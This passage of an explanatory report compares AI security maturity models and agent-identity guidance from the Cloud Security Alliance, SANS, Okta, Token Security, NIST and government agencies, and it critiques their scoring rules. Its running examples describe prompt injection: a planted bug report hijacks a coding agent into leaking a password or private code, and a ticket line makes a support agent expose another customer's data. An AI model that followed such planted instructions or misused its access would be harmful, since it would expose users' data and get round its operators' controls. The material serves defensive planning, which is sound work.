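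Cycode objects more generally that only one of the twelve categories is devoted to coding agents, in a model that is mostly about AI systems a company deploys rather than those that help build its products. Cycode has a commercial interest in that argument, and the count is slightly unfair, since IAM, MON and APP also apply to coding agents. But the placement of DEV, the category named after coding assistants, supports the objection. It is in the procedural domain, which companies tend to bring to maturity last, although coding assistants are often among the first AI tools they adopt.

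### The AI Controls Matrix and its questionnaire

The Cloud Security Alliance covers the security of a particular system in a separate catalogue, the AI Controls Matrix. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, reports that it has 247 controls in 18 domains. The domains include datacentre security and human resources, according to Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, which the CSA AISMM leaves to the company's general security programme. The matrix has no maturity levels.

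Some controls are very short. AIS-11 reads in full, "Establish security boundaries for agents." The instructions to auditors are more detailed and differ by the company's role. For companies that build AI applications, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) tell the auditor to verify that the company has defined, documented and approved each agent's role, the actions it may take and the APIs it can reach.

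Two neighbouring controls also apply to the bug-fixing agent. AIS-09 requires the company to validate, filter, modify or block harmful input, such as the planted bug report. AIS-10 requires the same for output, such as a description that contains the password. For both controls, the auditor looks for documented processes, working technical measures, regular red-teaming and proof that the company fixed the problems found. If the company bought the agent, these instructions apply to the vendor, and the company has separate guidance as an "AI customer".

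A companion questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ, turns the controls into questions that a company can answer about itself or put to a supplier. According to Bregkou, the current version has 320 questions. An earlier version, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.0.2* (2025), includes the question "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" A "yes" would show that the policies are reviewed every year, but not that they are adequate.

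A company can submit its self-assessment to a public registry and receive "STAR for AI Level 1". Level 2 requires certification by an outside auditor. These levels describe who checked the claims, which is close to what Saleme found missing from OWASP's matrix. They are separate from the five maturity levels in the CSA AISMM, so a company could hold STAR Level 2 for one product while its security programme was at maturity level 3.

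Bregkou also compares the catalogue with laws and other standards. The EU AI Act has "no gap" for 50 of the 247 controls, which means that the Act fully covers 20% of the catalogue. This percentage doesn't show how much of the Act a company would satisfy by adopting the catalogue. AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, has a full gap for 104 controls, but 97 of those are deliberately left to general security standards. The remaining seven include a control against prompt injection.

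The CSA AISMM refers to these controls by number, so a company aiming for level 4 in Model Security can look up which controls it will probably need. But some of the model's objectives have no equivalent in the catalogue. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance mentions a level 2 indicator in which staff reconcile three sources by hand. For an inventory of agents, those might be purchase records, login records and a list of access tokens. Reconciling them by hand is a useful sign that a company has moved beyond level 1, but nobody would recommend it as a permanent control.

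### Why most companies shouldn't aim for level 5

The Cloud Security Alliance advises companies not to aim for level 5 in every category, and says most companies shouldn't aim for it in most categories. Level 5 is expensive, the step up from level 4 is often large, and for many uses of AI the further reduction in risk isn't worth the cost. Many enterprises could reasonably aim for level 3 or 4 in the foundational and structural categories, and for level 4 or 5 only where their own use of AI makes a category especially important. Small companies, or those new to AI, may start by aiming for level 2 or 3.

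This general advice sets no target for the procedural categories, including DEV. A company that lets agents write its software would benefit from treating DEV as one of its especially important categories.

According to Cycode, this warning has usually disappeared by the time a maturity model reaches a steering committee, and level 5 has become the plan. Cycode gives no figures for this, but the format encourages it, because a score of 3 out of 5 looks like failure even if level 3 was the right choice.

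### From a few indicators to a whole level

The CSA AISMM has one to three objectives per level, so it relies on the inference that a company that meets them probably also has many other capabilities that nobody checked. The cloud model relies on the same inference, but IANS cautions that meeting an objective makes a company "likely to be at or around" a level, not definitively there.

The probability that a company meeting a level 3 objective is truly at level 3 or above depends on how often less mature companies also meet it. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 companies are truly at level 3 or above for identity, and that 270 of those 300 meet a certain level 3 objective, as do 70 of the other 700. Of the 340 companies that meet it, 270 (79%) are truly at level 3 or above.

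A second objective with the same error rates can help a lot. If the two are independent within each group, 243 mature companies and 7 immature ones will meet both, so 97% of the companies that meet both are mature. But if a company can meet both by buying one product, the same 70 immature companies may pass twice, and the second objective adds nothing.

The inference is therefore strongest for objectives that are hard to meet without other capabilities. A company that can trace any agent's action to a responsible person within an hour must have separate agent identities, usable logs and staff who know how to search them. An objective that required only a written policy on agents would be much weaker evidence, because one person could write it in an afternoon.

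The inference also weakens once companies know which indicators count. If half of the 700 less mature companies work specifically on the objective in the example and meet it, 620 companies pass, but only 270 of them are at level 3. The inference is then right 44% of the time, even though the objective hasn't changed and all 620 companies can produce genuine evidence that they meet it.

A company might give each registered agent its own short-lived credential because an assessor will check for that. If it doesn't also search for unregistered agents, an unregistered bug-fixing agent will keep using the developer's token. The registered agents can still open files they don't need unless the company narrows the permissions on their new credentials.

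IANS warns companies not to make the objectives their "sole operational targets". Yet its example of a good goal is to reach level 4 for monitoring in 12 months, as measured by those objectives. The Cloud Security Alliance offers nearly the same goal for AI. A manager with that deadline has an obvious reason to work on the few things an assessor will check. The alliance's membership programme could add to the pressure. According to its *From Cloud to AI*, members receive monthly guidance based on their maturity level and an annual report on their progress.

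Companies may also replace an objective with one that suits them better, provided the substitute represents the same level of maturity. This is sensible for a company that works in an unusual way, but the company itself usually judges whether the substitute is equivalent. It can therefore swap a hard objective for an easy one, and two companies at "level 3" may have met different requirements.

The indicators had also had less outside scrutiny than the rest of the model when it came out. *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (Mogull, 2026) reports that the categories and level definitions drew more than 600 public comments, but that the control objectives, which specialists had drafted and revised, had not yet been through public review. Mogull expected users to find some objectives too strict, some too lax and some missing. The cloud model's objectives went through public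 review before they were finalised. The Cloud Security Alliance says hundreds of organisations have used the cloud model, which is good evidence that people find it helpful but doesn't establish that its indicators identify the right level.

A company can test whether meeting the objectives is a reliable sign that it has reached the level. After it meets the level 3 objectives for identity, an internal auditor could pick ten related controls from the AI Controls Matrix that the objectives don't mention, without telling the identity team which ones, and check how many are in place. If eight or nine are, the objectives were probably a fair guide, but if only two are, the company has met the objectives without reaching level 3.

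## The SANS model and its scoring rules

The SANS Institute's model gives a company one overall stage from 1 to 5, whereas the Cloud Security Alliance gives it twelve separate levels. The company answers fifteen questions, and an online tool calculates the stage from the answers. A single number can hide a serious weakness, so SANS added rules that lower the result when the answers are uneven or undocumented. These rules catch some weaknesses but can miss others, such as the bug-fixing agent's borrowed token.

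### Three pillars and five stages

According to the SANS Institute (2026), Chris Cochran, its vice president of AI security, wrote the model because security leaders had read the AI standards and still didn't know where to start. The *SANS AI Security Maturity Model™ eBook* (Cochran, 2026) divides the subject into three pillars. Protect covers the security of the AI systems a company runs, including its agents. Utilize covers the security team's own use of AI to detect and respond to attacks. Govern covers policy, risk management and oversight.

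The five stages are Unaware/Ad Hoc, Reactive/Policy-Emerging, Defined/Risk-Informed, Managed/Integrated and Optimizing/Adaptive. A company can't leave stage 1 until it has classified its data, because it can't write an effective AI policy without knowing where its sensitive data is. From stage 3 on, it must manage its non-human identities and document a human owner for every agent it deploys.

SANS doesn't expect every company to aim for stage 5. Stage 2 may be enough for a company that only uses basic AI features built into other products. Most companies that process regulated data or run AI for customers should aim for stage 3 or above.

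### The fifteen questions

The questions are in the SANS Institute's *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026), a self-assessment that takes about ten minutes.

| Pillar | Questions |
|---|---|
| Protect | 1. Inventory and ownership of AI systems; 2. Supply chain; 3. Agent identity and authorisation; 4. Adversarial testing; 5. Secure development |
| Utilize | 6. Threat detection; 7. Triage, response and automation; 8. Threat hunting; 9. The security team's AI skills; 10. Checking vendors' claims about AI |
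| Govern | 11. Acceptable use policy; 12. Governance structure; 13. Risk management; 14. Incident response and audit trails; 15. Staff training |

Each answer is a score from 0 to 5, and a short description, or anchor, explains what each score means. Scores 0 and 1 share an anchor. Questions 3, 5 and 14 matter most for the bug-fixing agent:

| Score | Question 3: agent identity | Question 5: secure development | Question 14: incidents and audit trails |
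|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Agents share or reuse the credentials of people or services, with no limits on access | Teams build AI without the security department | The company has no incident response for AI, and ownership is unclear |
| 2 | Some agents have their own credentials, but limits on access are inconsistent | Projects consult security staff case by case | The general incident process covers AI, with no procedures specific to it |
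| 3 | Every agent has its own identity, limited access and a documented human owner | Architecture standards exist, and security is part of the development lifecycle | AI has its own procedures, trace IDs link an agent's steps and tool calls in the logs, and the company has decided who owns security and reliability incidents |
| 4 | The company manages non-human identities from creation to removal, and replaces and retires credentials automatically | Secure pipelines, records of model versions and origins, real-time detection of prompt injection, and execution guardrails on agents' API calls are in operation | Records show the agent's reasoning and decisions, and the company tracks how long it takes to detect and respond to AI incidents |
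| 5 | Zero trust extends to agents, which receive permissions only when they need them and according to context | Defences adapt and improve, and staff continually cause deliberate failures to test resilience | Lessons from incidents continually improve the defences |

A company whose agents all run on borrowed tokens scores 0 or 1 on question 3. If the bug-fixing agent is the only one that does, the company can score 2, because some of its agents have their own credentials. A score of 3 requires a separate identity for every agent, which a company can only claim if its inventory is complete. But a 3 doesn't require credentials to expire. The company could issue the bug-fixing agent its own token, limit it to one repository, name the developer as owner and never change the token.

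Question 5 mentions runtime guardrails and prompt injection detection, but its anchors don't require either until score 4. A company could therefore reach stage 3 with nothing in place to stop the planted bug report. OWASP's matrix, by contrast, requires automatic enforcement at level 3.

Question 5 also covers several subjects at once. A company that buys all its models has no training pipeline to secure, and one with strict guardrails but no record of its model versions falls between 3 and 4. In an interview for SecureTalk's *An AI Security Maturity Model for CISOs, with Chris Cochran (SANS)* (2026), Cochran acknowledged that some questions won't apply to every company and advised users to work out the intent behind a question. That is sensible for a company planning its own improvements, but two companies with the same controls may then give themselves different scores.

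Question 14 is whether the company can prove the chain of authority from a person's approval to an agent's action. Trace IDs would link the agent's steps, but if the agent borrowed a developer's token, those steps would still be recorded under the developer's name. A high score on question 14 therefore means much less when the score on question 3 is low.

The "ownership" in question 14 refers to how incidents are divided between teams. Cochran assigns prompt injection, data theft and model theft to the security team, and harmful bias, hallucination and legal liability to the legal or risk department. OWASP opposes such a split. Under the SANS division, who takes charge could depend on whether an attacker was involved, which responders may not know at first. A company that follows SANS would need an interim rule, such as having the security team lead until it has ruled out an attack.

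None of the fifteen questions mentions coding agents. Question 5 covers how a company builds AI, not how it uses AI to build software. A company could answer every question without saying whether anyone reviews the code its agents write or whether it isolates their test runs. Question 2 covers the origin of models, plugins, outside agents and AI services, but not of the ordinary software packages an agent may decide to install.

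Some of the highest scores depend on reputation more than security. To score 5 on question 12, a company must be recognised externally for its governance and must influence industry standards. To score 5 on question 15, it must attract outside talent through its expertise and mentor other organisations. A company could control its agents very well without doing any of this.

### From fifteen answers to one stage

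The SANS Institute tells respondents to cap their own answer at 2, before scoring, if they can describe a practice but can't point to a document, policy or metric. Cochran describes the cap as automatic, but it works only if respondents apply it honestly. The evidence requirement is also easy to meet, because a written policy counts even if nobody follows it, whereas *AgentStripes* grades the strength of the evidence.

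The tool then combines the three pillar scores. By default Protect and Govern each have a weight of 35% and Utilize has 30%:

overall score = 0.35 × Protect + 0.30 × Utilize + 0.35 × Govern

Suppose a company scores 4 for Protect, 5 for Utilize and 2 for Govern. Its overall score is 0.35 × 4 + 0.30 × 5 + 0.35 × 2 = 3.6. SANS then applies two caps:

- **Governance Floor Rule:** the overall stage can be at most one above the Govern pillar.
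- **Minimum Pillar Rule:** the overall stage can be at most one above the lowest pillar.

Govern is the lowest pillar here, so both rules limit the company to stage 3. Without them, 3.6 would round to stage 4. The rules have a larger effect when scores are more uneven. A company with scores of 5, 5 and 1 also gets 3.6, but it can't go above stage 2.

The Governance Floor Rule appears to be redundant, because the Minimum Pillar Rule already limits the overall stage to one above the lowest pillar, and the lowest pillar can't be higher than Govern. The rules could differ only through rounding, since the Governance Floor Rule refers to the Govern pillar's "stage" and the Minimum Pillar Rule refers to the lowest pillar's "score". Suppose Govern is lowest, at 2.6. If the tool rounds that down to 2 for the Governance Floor Rule but up to 3 for the Minimum Pillar Rule, the first rule would limit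 the company to stage 3 while the second would allow stage 4, so the Governance Floor Rule would matter. The self-assessment doesn't explain the rounding.

SANS may have kept the separate rule for emphasis. It argues that without governance, using AI for defence becomes uncontrolled experimentation and the people responsible for Protect have no policy to back them. But the Minimum Pillar Rule treats all three pillars alike, so a low score for Utilize restricts a company as much as a low score for Govern.

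The weights also depend on the industry. Govern counts for 40% in government and defence, and for 45% in education and research. A company that scores 3 for Protect, 3 for Utilize and 4.4 for Govern has an overall score of 3.49 with the default weights and 3.63 with the education and research weights. If the tool rounds to the nearest whole number, the company is at stage 3 in the first case and stage 4 in the second. Cochran told SecureTalk that companies may also change the weights themselves, so anyone comparing two companies' stages needs to know which weights each one used.

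### What the averages hide

The caps are based on comparisons between pillars, not between the answers within a pillar. SANS doesn't explain in the self-assessment how five answers become a pillar score. The simplest method would be to take their mean, but then a pillar could score well despite one very bad answer.

Suppose a company scores 4 on four of the five Protect questions and 0 on agent identity, because all its agents run on employees' tokens. Its mean Protect score is 16 ÷ 5 = 3.2. If it scores 3 for both Utilize and Govern, its overall score is 3.07, which gives stage 3 whether the tool rounds down or to the nearest whole number. The caps would allow stage 4, so they have no effect here.

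But the eBook requires companies to manage non-human identities from stage 3 onward. The tool would therefore place the company at stage 3, while the eBook's rules would place it lower. A manager who uses only the tool may never find out about the conflict.

Even if the tool used a stricter method within each pillar, a company could reach stage 3 with weak identity controls. A company that scores 2 for Protect, 5 for Utilize and 4 for Govern has an overall score of 3.6, and the caps allow stage 3. Its Protect score of 2 may mean that only some of its agents have their own credentials.

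SANS could fix the problem by extending its rule to the questions. If a pillar's score could be at most one point above its lowest answer, a 0 on agent identity would limit Protect to 1 and the whole company to stage 2. *AgentStripes* has a similar gate for passwords and keys. Until SANS changes its scoring, a company should check its answer to question 3 whatever its overall stage.

### Least agency

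Cochran also includes the principle of least agency, under which a company confirms that an agent needs its autonomy before deciding on the agent's permissions and identity. Least agency limits what an agent can decide and do without a person, whereas least privilege limits what it can reach.

A company could satisfy least privilege by giving the bug-fixing agent its own token, with access only to the code that the bug concerns and permission to open a change. But the agent would still choose which bug reports to work on and post its descriptions without supervision. A planted instruction could therefore make it publish private code, using only the read access and posting permission that it needs for its work.

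To apply least agency, the company would ask whether the agent has to make those choices. Perhaps a developer could pick the bug, then read the description and post it herself. The agent would no longer need permission to post, so the company could give it a narrower token. The order matters because a team that sets permissions first will grant whatever the current design requires, and may never ask whether a less autonomous design would do.

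The principle doesn't settle how much autonomy is necessary, and people may reasonably disagree. A company that wants bugs fixed overnight can argue that nobody will be awake to approve anything. Each approval also takes someone's time, and a reviewer who sees fifty harmless descriptions a day may stop reading them properly. The company still has to weigh the harm an unattended agent could do against the work it would save.

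TechRepublic credits OWASP with introducing the principle of least agency in its Top 10 for agents, which Sotiropoulos and colleagues released five months before the SANS model. Cochran aligned his model with that list, so it is hard to accept his claim in the SANS Institute's announcement that least agency is original guidance practitioners couldn't find anywhere else. His contribution is to place the principle in a staged programme, with a clear instruction to consider autonomy before permissions.

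However, none of the fifteen questions covers whether a company has done this. Question 1, on the approved use for each system, comes closest, and question 3 covers least privilege. A company could score 5 on both without having considered whether its agents need to act alone. Question 7 even gives higher scores for autonomy in defence. A company scores 4 if its systems respond to some attacks autonomously, and 5 if AI agents may carry out first-line repairs and its infrastructure can heal itself.

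### Whether using AI for defence belongs in the score

The CSA AISMM leaves out the security team's own use of AI. The Cloud Security Alliance covers that in a separate maturity model, which runs from manual work to delegation to AI. SANS puts both subjects in one score because it believes companies can't defend themselves against attackers who use AI unless they use it too.

*Own AI Securely with SANS*, Lee's 2025 plan from which Cochran took the three pillars, supports this by claiming that AI lets attackers work at least 47 times faster than in the past. The calculation is wrong. Lee compares a test in which an automated tool gained full privileges in about 60 seconds with human attacks that took 60 to 79 minutes, which makes the tool 60 to 79 times faster. He instead gives 120 to 158 times and says he halved those figures to reach 47, but half of them is 60 to 79. The human figure also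 partly measures how long attackers took to move from one computer to another, and the fastest of them needed only about 7 minutes. Lee's general point still stands, since even 7 minutes is much longer than 60 seconds, but 47 is not a reliable measure of the difference.

The small size of security teams would be a good reason to include Utilize if its questions were about monitoring agents, but they are about detecting and handling threats in general. Lee cites a 2024 SANS survey in which most security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks, had only 2 to 10 full-time analysts. A team that small can't read every log entry from agents that work day and night, but an AI monitoring tool might notice within seconds that the bug-fixing agent had opened a password file.

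Cochran gave SecureTalk a different reason for the pillar. At the dinners he holds for security leaders, about half the guests usually describe themselves as AI sceptics, and he tells them they can no longer be. He compares them to a brilliant mathematician who applies to NASA but refuses to use a computer. The pillar is therefore partly meant to persuade companies to adopt AI. SANS also sells courses on using AI in defence, and Lee lists several alongside his argument.

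Using AI for defence can create new risks. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of a detection agent that mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack. Other defence agents act on the alert and start shutting systems down, which causes an outage. Agents that can isolate computers need powerful permissions, so the company has to control them as carefully as any other agent. A company that raises its answer to question 7 from 3 to 5 may respond faster, but it also has more to protect.

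The scoring doesn't reflect this trade-off. A company that scores 3 in every pillar has an overall score of 3. If it raises Utilize to 5 and changes nothing else, its overall score becomes 3.6, which rounds to stage 4, although it controls its agents no better than before.

The opposite case is worse, because the Minimum Pillar Rule limits a company with 4 for Protect, 4 for Govern and 1 for Utilize to stage 2, despite its overall score of 3.1. That is the same stage as a company with 2 in every pillar, where some agents may still share credentials and nobody has written procedures for an AI incident. SANS gives Utilize a lower weight because it considers the other pillars more fundamental, but the cap largely cancels the effect of that lower weight when Utilize has the lowest score.

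This could affect many companies. In SANS's 2025 survey, which Lee also cites, 42% of security operations centres used machine-learning tools without customising them, which would earn a 2 on question 6. Generative AI tools scored 2 out of 4 for satisfaction, among the lowest of any technology in the survey. Some teams may have held back because the tools weren't yet good enough, and they would get a low maturity score for that judgement.

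Cochran allows users to change the weights, so a company that only wants to know how well it controls its own AI can leave out Utilize. Protect and Govern have equal weights by default, so the company can average their scores. The company with scores of 4, 1 and 4 would then be at stage 4 instead of stage 2. The company with 4, 5 and 2 would stay at stage 3, because its weakness is in governance.

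## Maturity models for the identities of AI agents

One of the SANS assessment's fifteen questions covers agents' identities. Identity maturity models devote a whole scale to the subject, from companies that don't know which credentials their agents use to companies that create, limit and cancel every agent's access automatically. All three public models come from vendors or their staff.

The most detailed maturity model for agent identities is in *Governing AI Agent Identities* (Borah, 2026), which is on the Cloud Security Alliance's website but wasn't written by the Alliance. Borah works for Akto, a company that sells security software for agents, so his five stages are one vendor employee's proposal and don't have the same standing as the CSA AISMM.

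### Borah's five stages

Borah's main example is a customer support agent. A customer's ticket contains a question, followed by a line telling the agent to look up a different customer's account and include the details in its reply. The agent does so, and every access check passes, because its token can read the whole customer table. Someone had created the token from an existing role during a two-week pilot, and nobody narrowed its permissions afterwards. Those permissions determined how much data the planted line could expose.

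| Stage | What the company has done | What investigators can establish during an incident | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Untracked | Nothing. Agents use permanent credentials with inherited permissions and no owner | Nothing | Critical |
| 2. Discovered | Listed its agents' identities, though the list goes out of date | Which credentials exist | High |
| 3. Contextualized | Recorded each identity's owner, purpose and actual permissions, with periodic reviews | Who owns the agent, what it was for and what it could reach | Medium |
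| 4. Right-sized | Limited each identity to what its purpose needs, with temporary credentials that staff can revoke in real time | Whether the action was within the agent's permissions | Low |
| 5. Governed | Automated these controls for every new agent | Everything, without manual investigation | Minimal |

Borah's ratings for "blast radius", the damage that one compromised credential could do, don't fit his own descriptions. He lowers the rating from critical to high between stages 1 and 2, yet he writes that permissions are equally broad at both stages and that neither has monitoring for misuse. At stage 3, permissions shrink only if a periodic review removes some. Most of the real reduction comes at stage 4.

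He believes most companies stop at stage 2. He has no figures, but his explanation is plausible. Discovery produces a number that grows every quarter and looks good on a dashboard, whereas stage 3 means asking other teams who owns each agent and why it exists. He also warns that companies claim stage 4 because they have bought a secrets manager, software that stores passwords and keys safely. Storing the developer's token there would make it harder to steal but wouldn't limit what the bug-fixing agent could do with it.

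Borah also lists six things a company should have in place before an agent goes into production:

- an identity that the agent shares with no other agent or person
- a named owner, recorded at creation
- permissions justified by a stated purpose
- a credential that expires sooner than the company would expect to detect its misuse
- a complete log of the agent's actions, sent to the systems that look for attacks
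- a tested way to revoke access within seconds.

A company first meets all six requirements at stage 4. Borah tells companies to meet them before scoring themselves, so a company that followed this advice literally would never record a score below 4. For many companies, the requirements will be more useful than the stages because a team can apply them to one agent at a time.

### Okta's and Token Security's stages

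Two companies that sell identity products have published similar scales. Okta sells software that manages logins and access. Token Security, which specialises in non-human identities, published the *AI Agent Identity Security Maturity Model*.

| Stage | Token Security | Okta |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unseen: the company doesn't know which agents exist | Foundational: a central registry links every agent to a human owner |
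| 2 | Observed: it can see some agents but can't govern them | Scaling: short-lived tokens replace permanent ones, and software creates and removes accounts |
| 3 | Contextualized: it understands what agents are doing but only reacts | Advanced: software enforces least privilege, and agents retire when their owners leave |
| 4 | Controlled: access matches each agent's intent | Strategic: access depends on the current risk, and the company can quickly cut off a compromised agent |
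| 5 | Governed: security operates continuously | |

Token Security's scale is close to Borah's, and two of the stage names are identical. Okta's scale puts the steps in a different order. Okta expects every agent to have an owner at stage 1, while Borah expects this at stage 3. Okta also wants companies to replace long-lived tokens before they enforce least privilege, while Borah wants them to measure permissions first and then fix scope and lifetime together.

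Suppose a company has listed its agents, named their owners and issued tokens that expire within an hour, but hasn't checked what those tokens can access. It has done much of the work for Okta's stage 2 and some of the work for Borah's stage 4, but it would only be at Borah's stage 2 because it hasn't measured any permissions. Okta's order protects against stolen tokens sooner, while the company learns which agents are most dangerous by following Borah's, but gets no protection until someone acts on those findings.

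The stages also resemble the vendors' product descriptions. Token Security sells tools to discover agents, understand them and enforce least privilege, which is roughly the order of its stages. Okta's full guide lists the Okta features that support each stage. Agreement between the scales is therefore weak evidence that the order is right. Okta's guide, now titled *Agentic AI Blueprint Maturity Model*, links the stages to four questions from a vendor coalition called the Blueprint Alliance: where a company's agents are, what they can do, what they are doing, and how the company should respond.

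### What governments recommend

Government agencies, which have no identity products to sell, recommend many of the same controls. The main joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, came out in May 2026. Australia's national cybersecurity centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with CISA and the NSA from the US and the national centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The bug-fixing agent would not meet this standard while it can read the company's database password. The guidance has no maturity levels. It treats agents as part of ordinary cybersecurity and sorts their risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

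NIST is working on more technical advice. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to their agents. The project could include software development, but would leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In August, NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* drew on those responses to describe bad habits that companies are repeating with agents, such as sharing credentials.

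In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed with ten principles. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should go into a log it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

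The project is still at an early stage. NIST has released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and is still inviting feedback, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs it. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September executive order requires US federal agencies to use for AI.) Demonstrations and a final practice guide are yet to come, so companies have principles to follow but no tested NIST design to copy. In related work, NIST (2026) published final guidelines in September on protecting access tokens from misuse.

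### Inventory, owners and separate identities

An inventory reduces the number of agents that nobody is watching. ASD's ACSC recommends regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in it. The refusal matters most, because it lets the registry be used to control access. But it wouldn't stop the bug-fixing agent, whose token belongs to a legitimate employee, and a search for non-human identities could miss that agent for the same reason. Manual quarterly reviews are also impractical in many enterprises, where Borah reports that non-human identities outnumber human ones by more than 50 to 1.

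Giving each agent a human owner guards against abandonment, because someone is responsible for answering alerts and shutting the agent down when its project ends. At Okta's stage 3, the company removes an agent when its owner leaves. This prevents forgotten credentials, but it could also stop an agent that a whole team relies on, so the company needs a way to transfer ownership first. Ownership does not block an attack in progress, such as the planted bug report, which works equally well on an agent with an owner.

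A separate identity lets the company distinguish the agent's actions from the developer's and disable the agent without locking the developer out. ASD's ACSC advises developers to give each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates. With its own key, an agent can prove its identity, which makes it harder to impersonate unless someone steals the key. Booth and colleagues are considering SPIFFE, a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to running software.

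However, the new account may have far too much access, especially if someone copies the developer's permissions to it. The developer may also undo the separation by accident. MCP has a feature called elicitation, which lets an agent ask the user for more information. A hijacked agent could use it to ask for her password, even though MCP's documentation, as NIST points out, warns against using elicitation for sensitive information. If she answers, she has shared her credentials again.

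### Narrow and short-lived credentials

A credential's scope limits what anyone can do with it, and its expiry limits how long a stolen copy works. Many agents use static keys or "bearer" tokens, which work for whoever holds them, and people often leave these in configuration files and logs. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) ties a token to a cryptographic key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

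Without such protection, the time for which a stolen credential remains useful is roughly:

exposure = the smaller of (time until expiry) and (time to detect the theft + time to revoke the credential)

Borah gives the example of a one-year key at a company that takes three days to detect misuse. For most of that year, anyone who steals the key can use it for at least three days, and the expiry date makes no difference. If the credential lasts an hour, the thief can use it for at most an hour, even if nobody notices the theft.

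Credential expiry helps much less against prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't have to steal the credential. The agent already holds a valid one when it reads the planted text, and it can act within seconds. If a hijacked agent can renew its credential automatically, it may keep its access for as long as it runs.

Choosing the right scope is difficult too. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict at deployment. For example, a bug may appear in one part of the code and have its cause in another. If the company sets permissions too narrowly, the agent will fail at legitimate work and its users will ask for more access. The joint guidance recommends adjusting privileges for each sub-task and removing them when it ends. This avoids a permanent increase in privileges but requires a system to judge each request.

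### Acting on someone's behalf

Delegation gives an agent some of a person's authority without giving it that person's credentials. MCP bases its authorisation on the draft OAuth 2.1 standard, which lets a program obtain a token for limited access. When the program is an agent, the company also needs to record both parties, such as a bug-fixing agent and the developer it is working for.

This helps against the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with little access gets an agent with more access to act for them. In an example from ASD's ACSC, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, then uses the agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. A company can reduce this risk by allowing an action only if both the agent and the person behind the request have permission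 to do it.

Borah's support agent shows why limiting a token's scope may not be enough by itself. He argues that the leak would have been only a logged anomaly if the token had been limited to the one lookup the agent performs and had expired with the pilot. But if that lookup accepts any customer's account number, an agent with a valid token could still fetch the wrong account. To prevent this, the company would also have to tie each lookup to the customer who wrote the ticket.

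Authority can grow as agents pass work to one another. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification intended to carry information about the original authority from one agent to the next, so that permissions narrow at each step. The joint guidance calls for an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants whenever an agent delegates.

A delegation record identifies the person an agent works for, but that person may not have written the instruction the agent is following. If the bug-fixing agent opens the password file because a stranger asked for it in a bug report, the record will still correctly show that the agent was working for the developer. Booth and colleagues want to explore tracking where prompts and data came from, so that access decisions can take this into account. The company could then, for example, refuse the agent access to sensitive files once it had read a stranger's bug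 report.

### A decision for each request

Some systems check an agent's permissions when it starts and then reuse the result. ASD's ACSC describes a support system that gives a third-party scheduling component broad access at start-up. An attacker who takes over the component can use account-management functions that should have required a new check, and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend that a central policy service approve or deny each request as it arrives.

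At Okta's highest stage, these decisions depend on the resource, the tool and the sensitivity of the request. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests helps by letting software request more specific permissions than a broad category such as "read and write". The policy service can then refuse access to the password file while allowing access to the source code. It is much less able to catch a harmful request that looks like normal work. Checks on individual tool calls can also examine the inputs, but they have the same weakness when a harmful input looks ordinary.

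Referring every doubtful request to a person isn't a good solution, because people who see too many stop reading them. NIST calls this "consent fatigue" and compares it to attacks in which criminals send so many login prompts that the victim eventually approves one.

### Revocation and the time it takes

Borah suggests that companies measure how long a credential stays usable after it is compromised. This is more informative than the share of agents in the inventory, since a company could list every agent and still take weeks to stop one. He also claims that this number can stand in for the whole model, because it can't be low unless the company has a current inventory, known owners, limited permissions and working revocation.

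Measuring how quickly an agent's access can be cut off is an incomplete test of a company's maturity. An administrator's token that expires after ten minutes would do well on this test, but an agent could delete a great deal in that time. A company can also get a good result by testing only the agents it knows about. In a harder drill, a tester would pick an unfamiliar, recently active token from the access logs and time how long the company took to identify its user and cancel the token.

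Revocation can't undo what has already happened, either. If the bug-fixing agent has posted the database password, revoking the agent's token leaves the password working until someone changes it.

### The bug-fixing agent with three different credentials

Suppose a planted bug report succeeds, and the agent follows the attacker's instructions. What it can reach depends on its credential.

With the developer's long-lived token, the agent can reach every repository she can, and any other system that accepts the token. It could copy private code from unrelated projects into a public description. If it can read the token, it could post that too, and the attacker could then use the token without the agent until someone revoked it. The logs would record all of this under the developer's name. This arrangement is stage 1 on Borah's scale.

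The company then gives the agent its own account with a permanent key and a named owner, and records its purpose and permissions. This is close to stage 3. The agent's actions now appear under its own name in the logs, and staff can disable it separately. They might discover that it has access to forty repositories and needs only one. Until they remove the extra access, an attacker who succeeds with a prompt injection can use all forty. Because the key is permanent, anyone who steals it can still use it indefinitely.

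At stage 4, the agent gets a credential that covers only one repository and expires when the task ends. The agent can't use it to access other projects, and a stolen copy soon becomes useless. But if the database password is in that repository, the agent can still read and post it, and the password won't expire with the credential. The company has to move the password out of the repository and change it.

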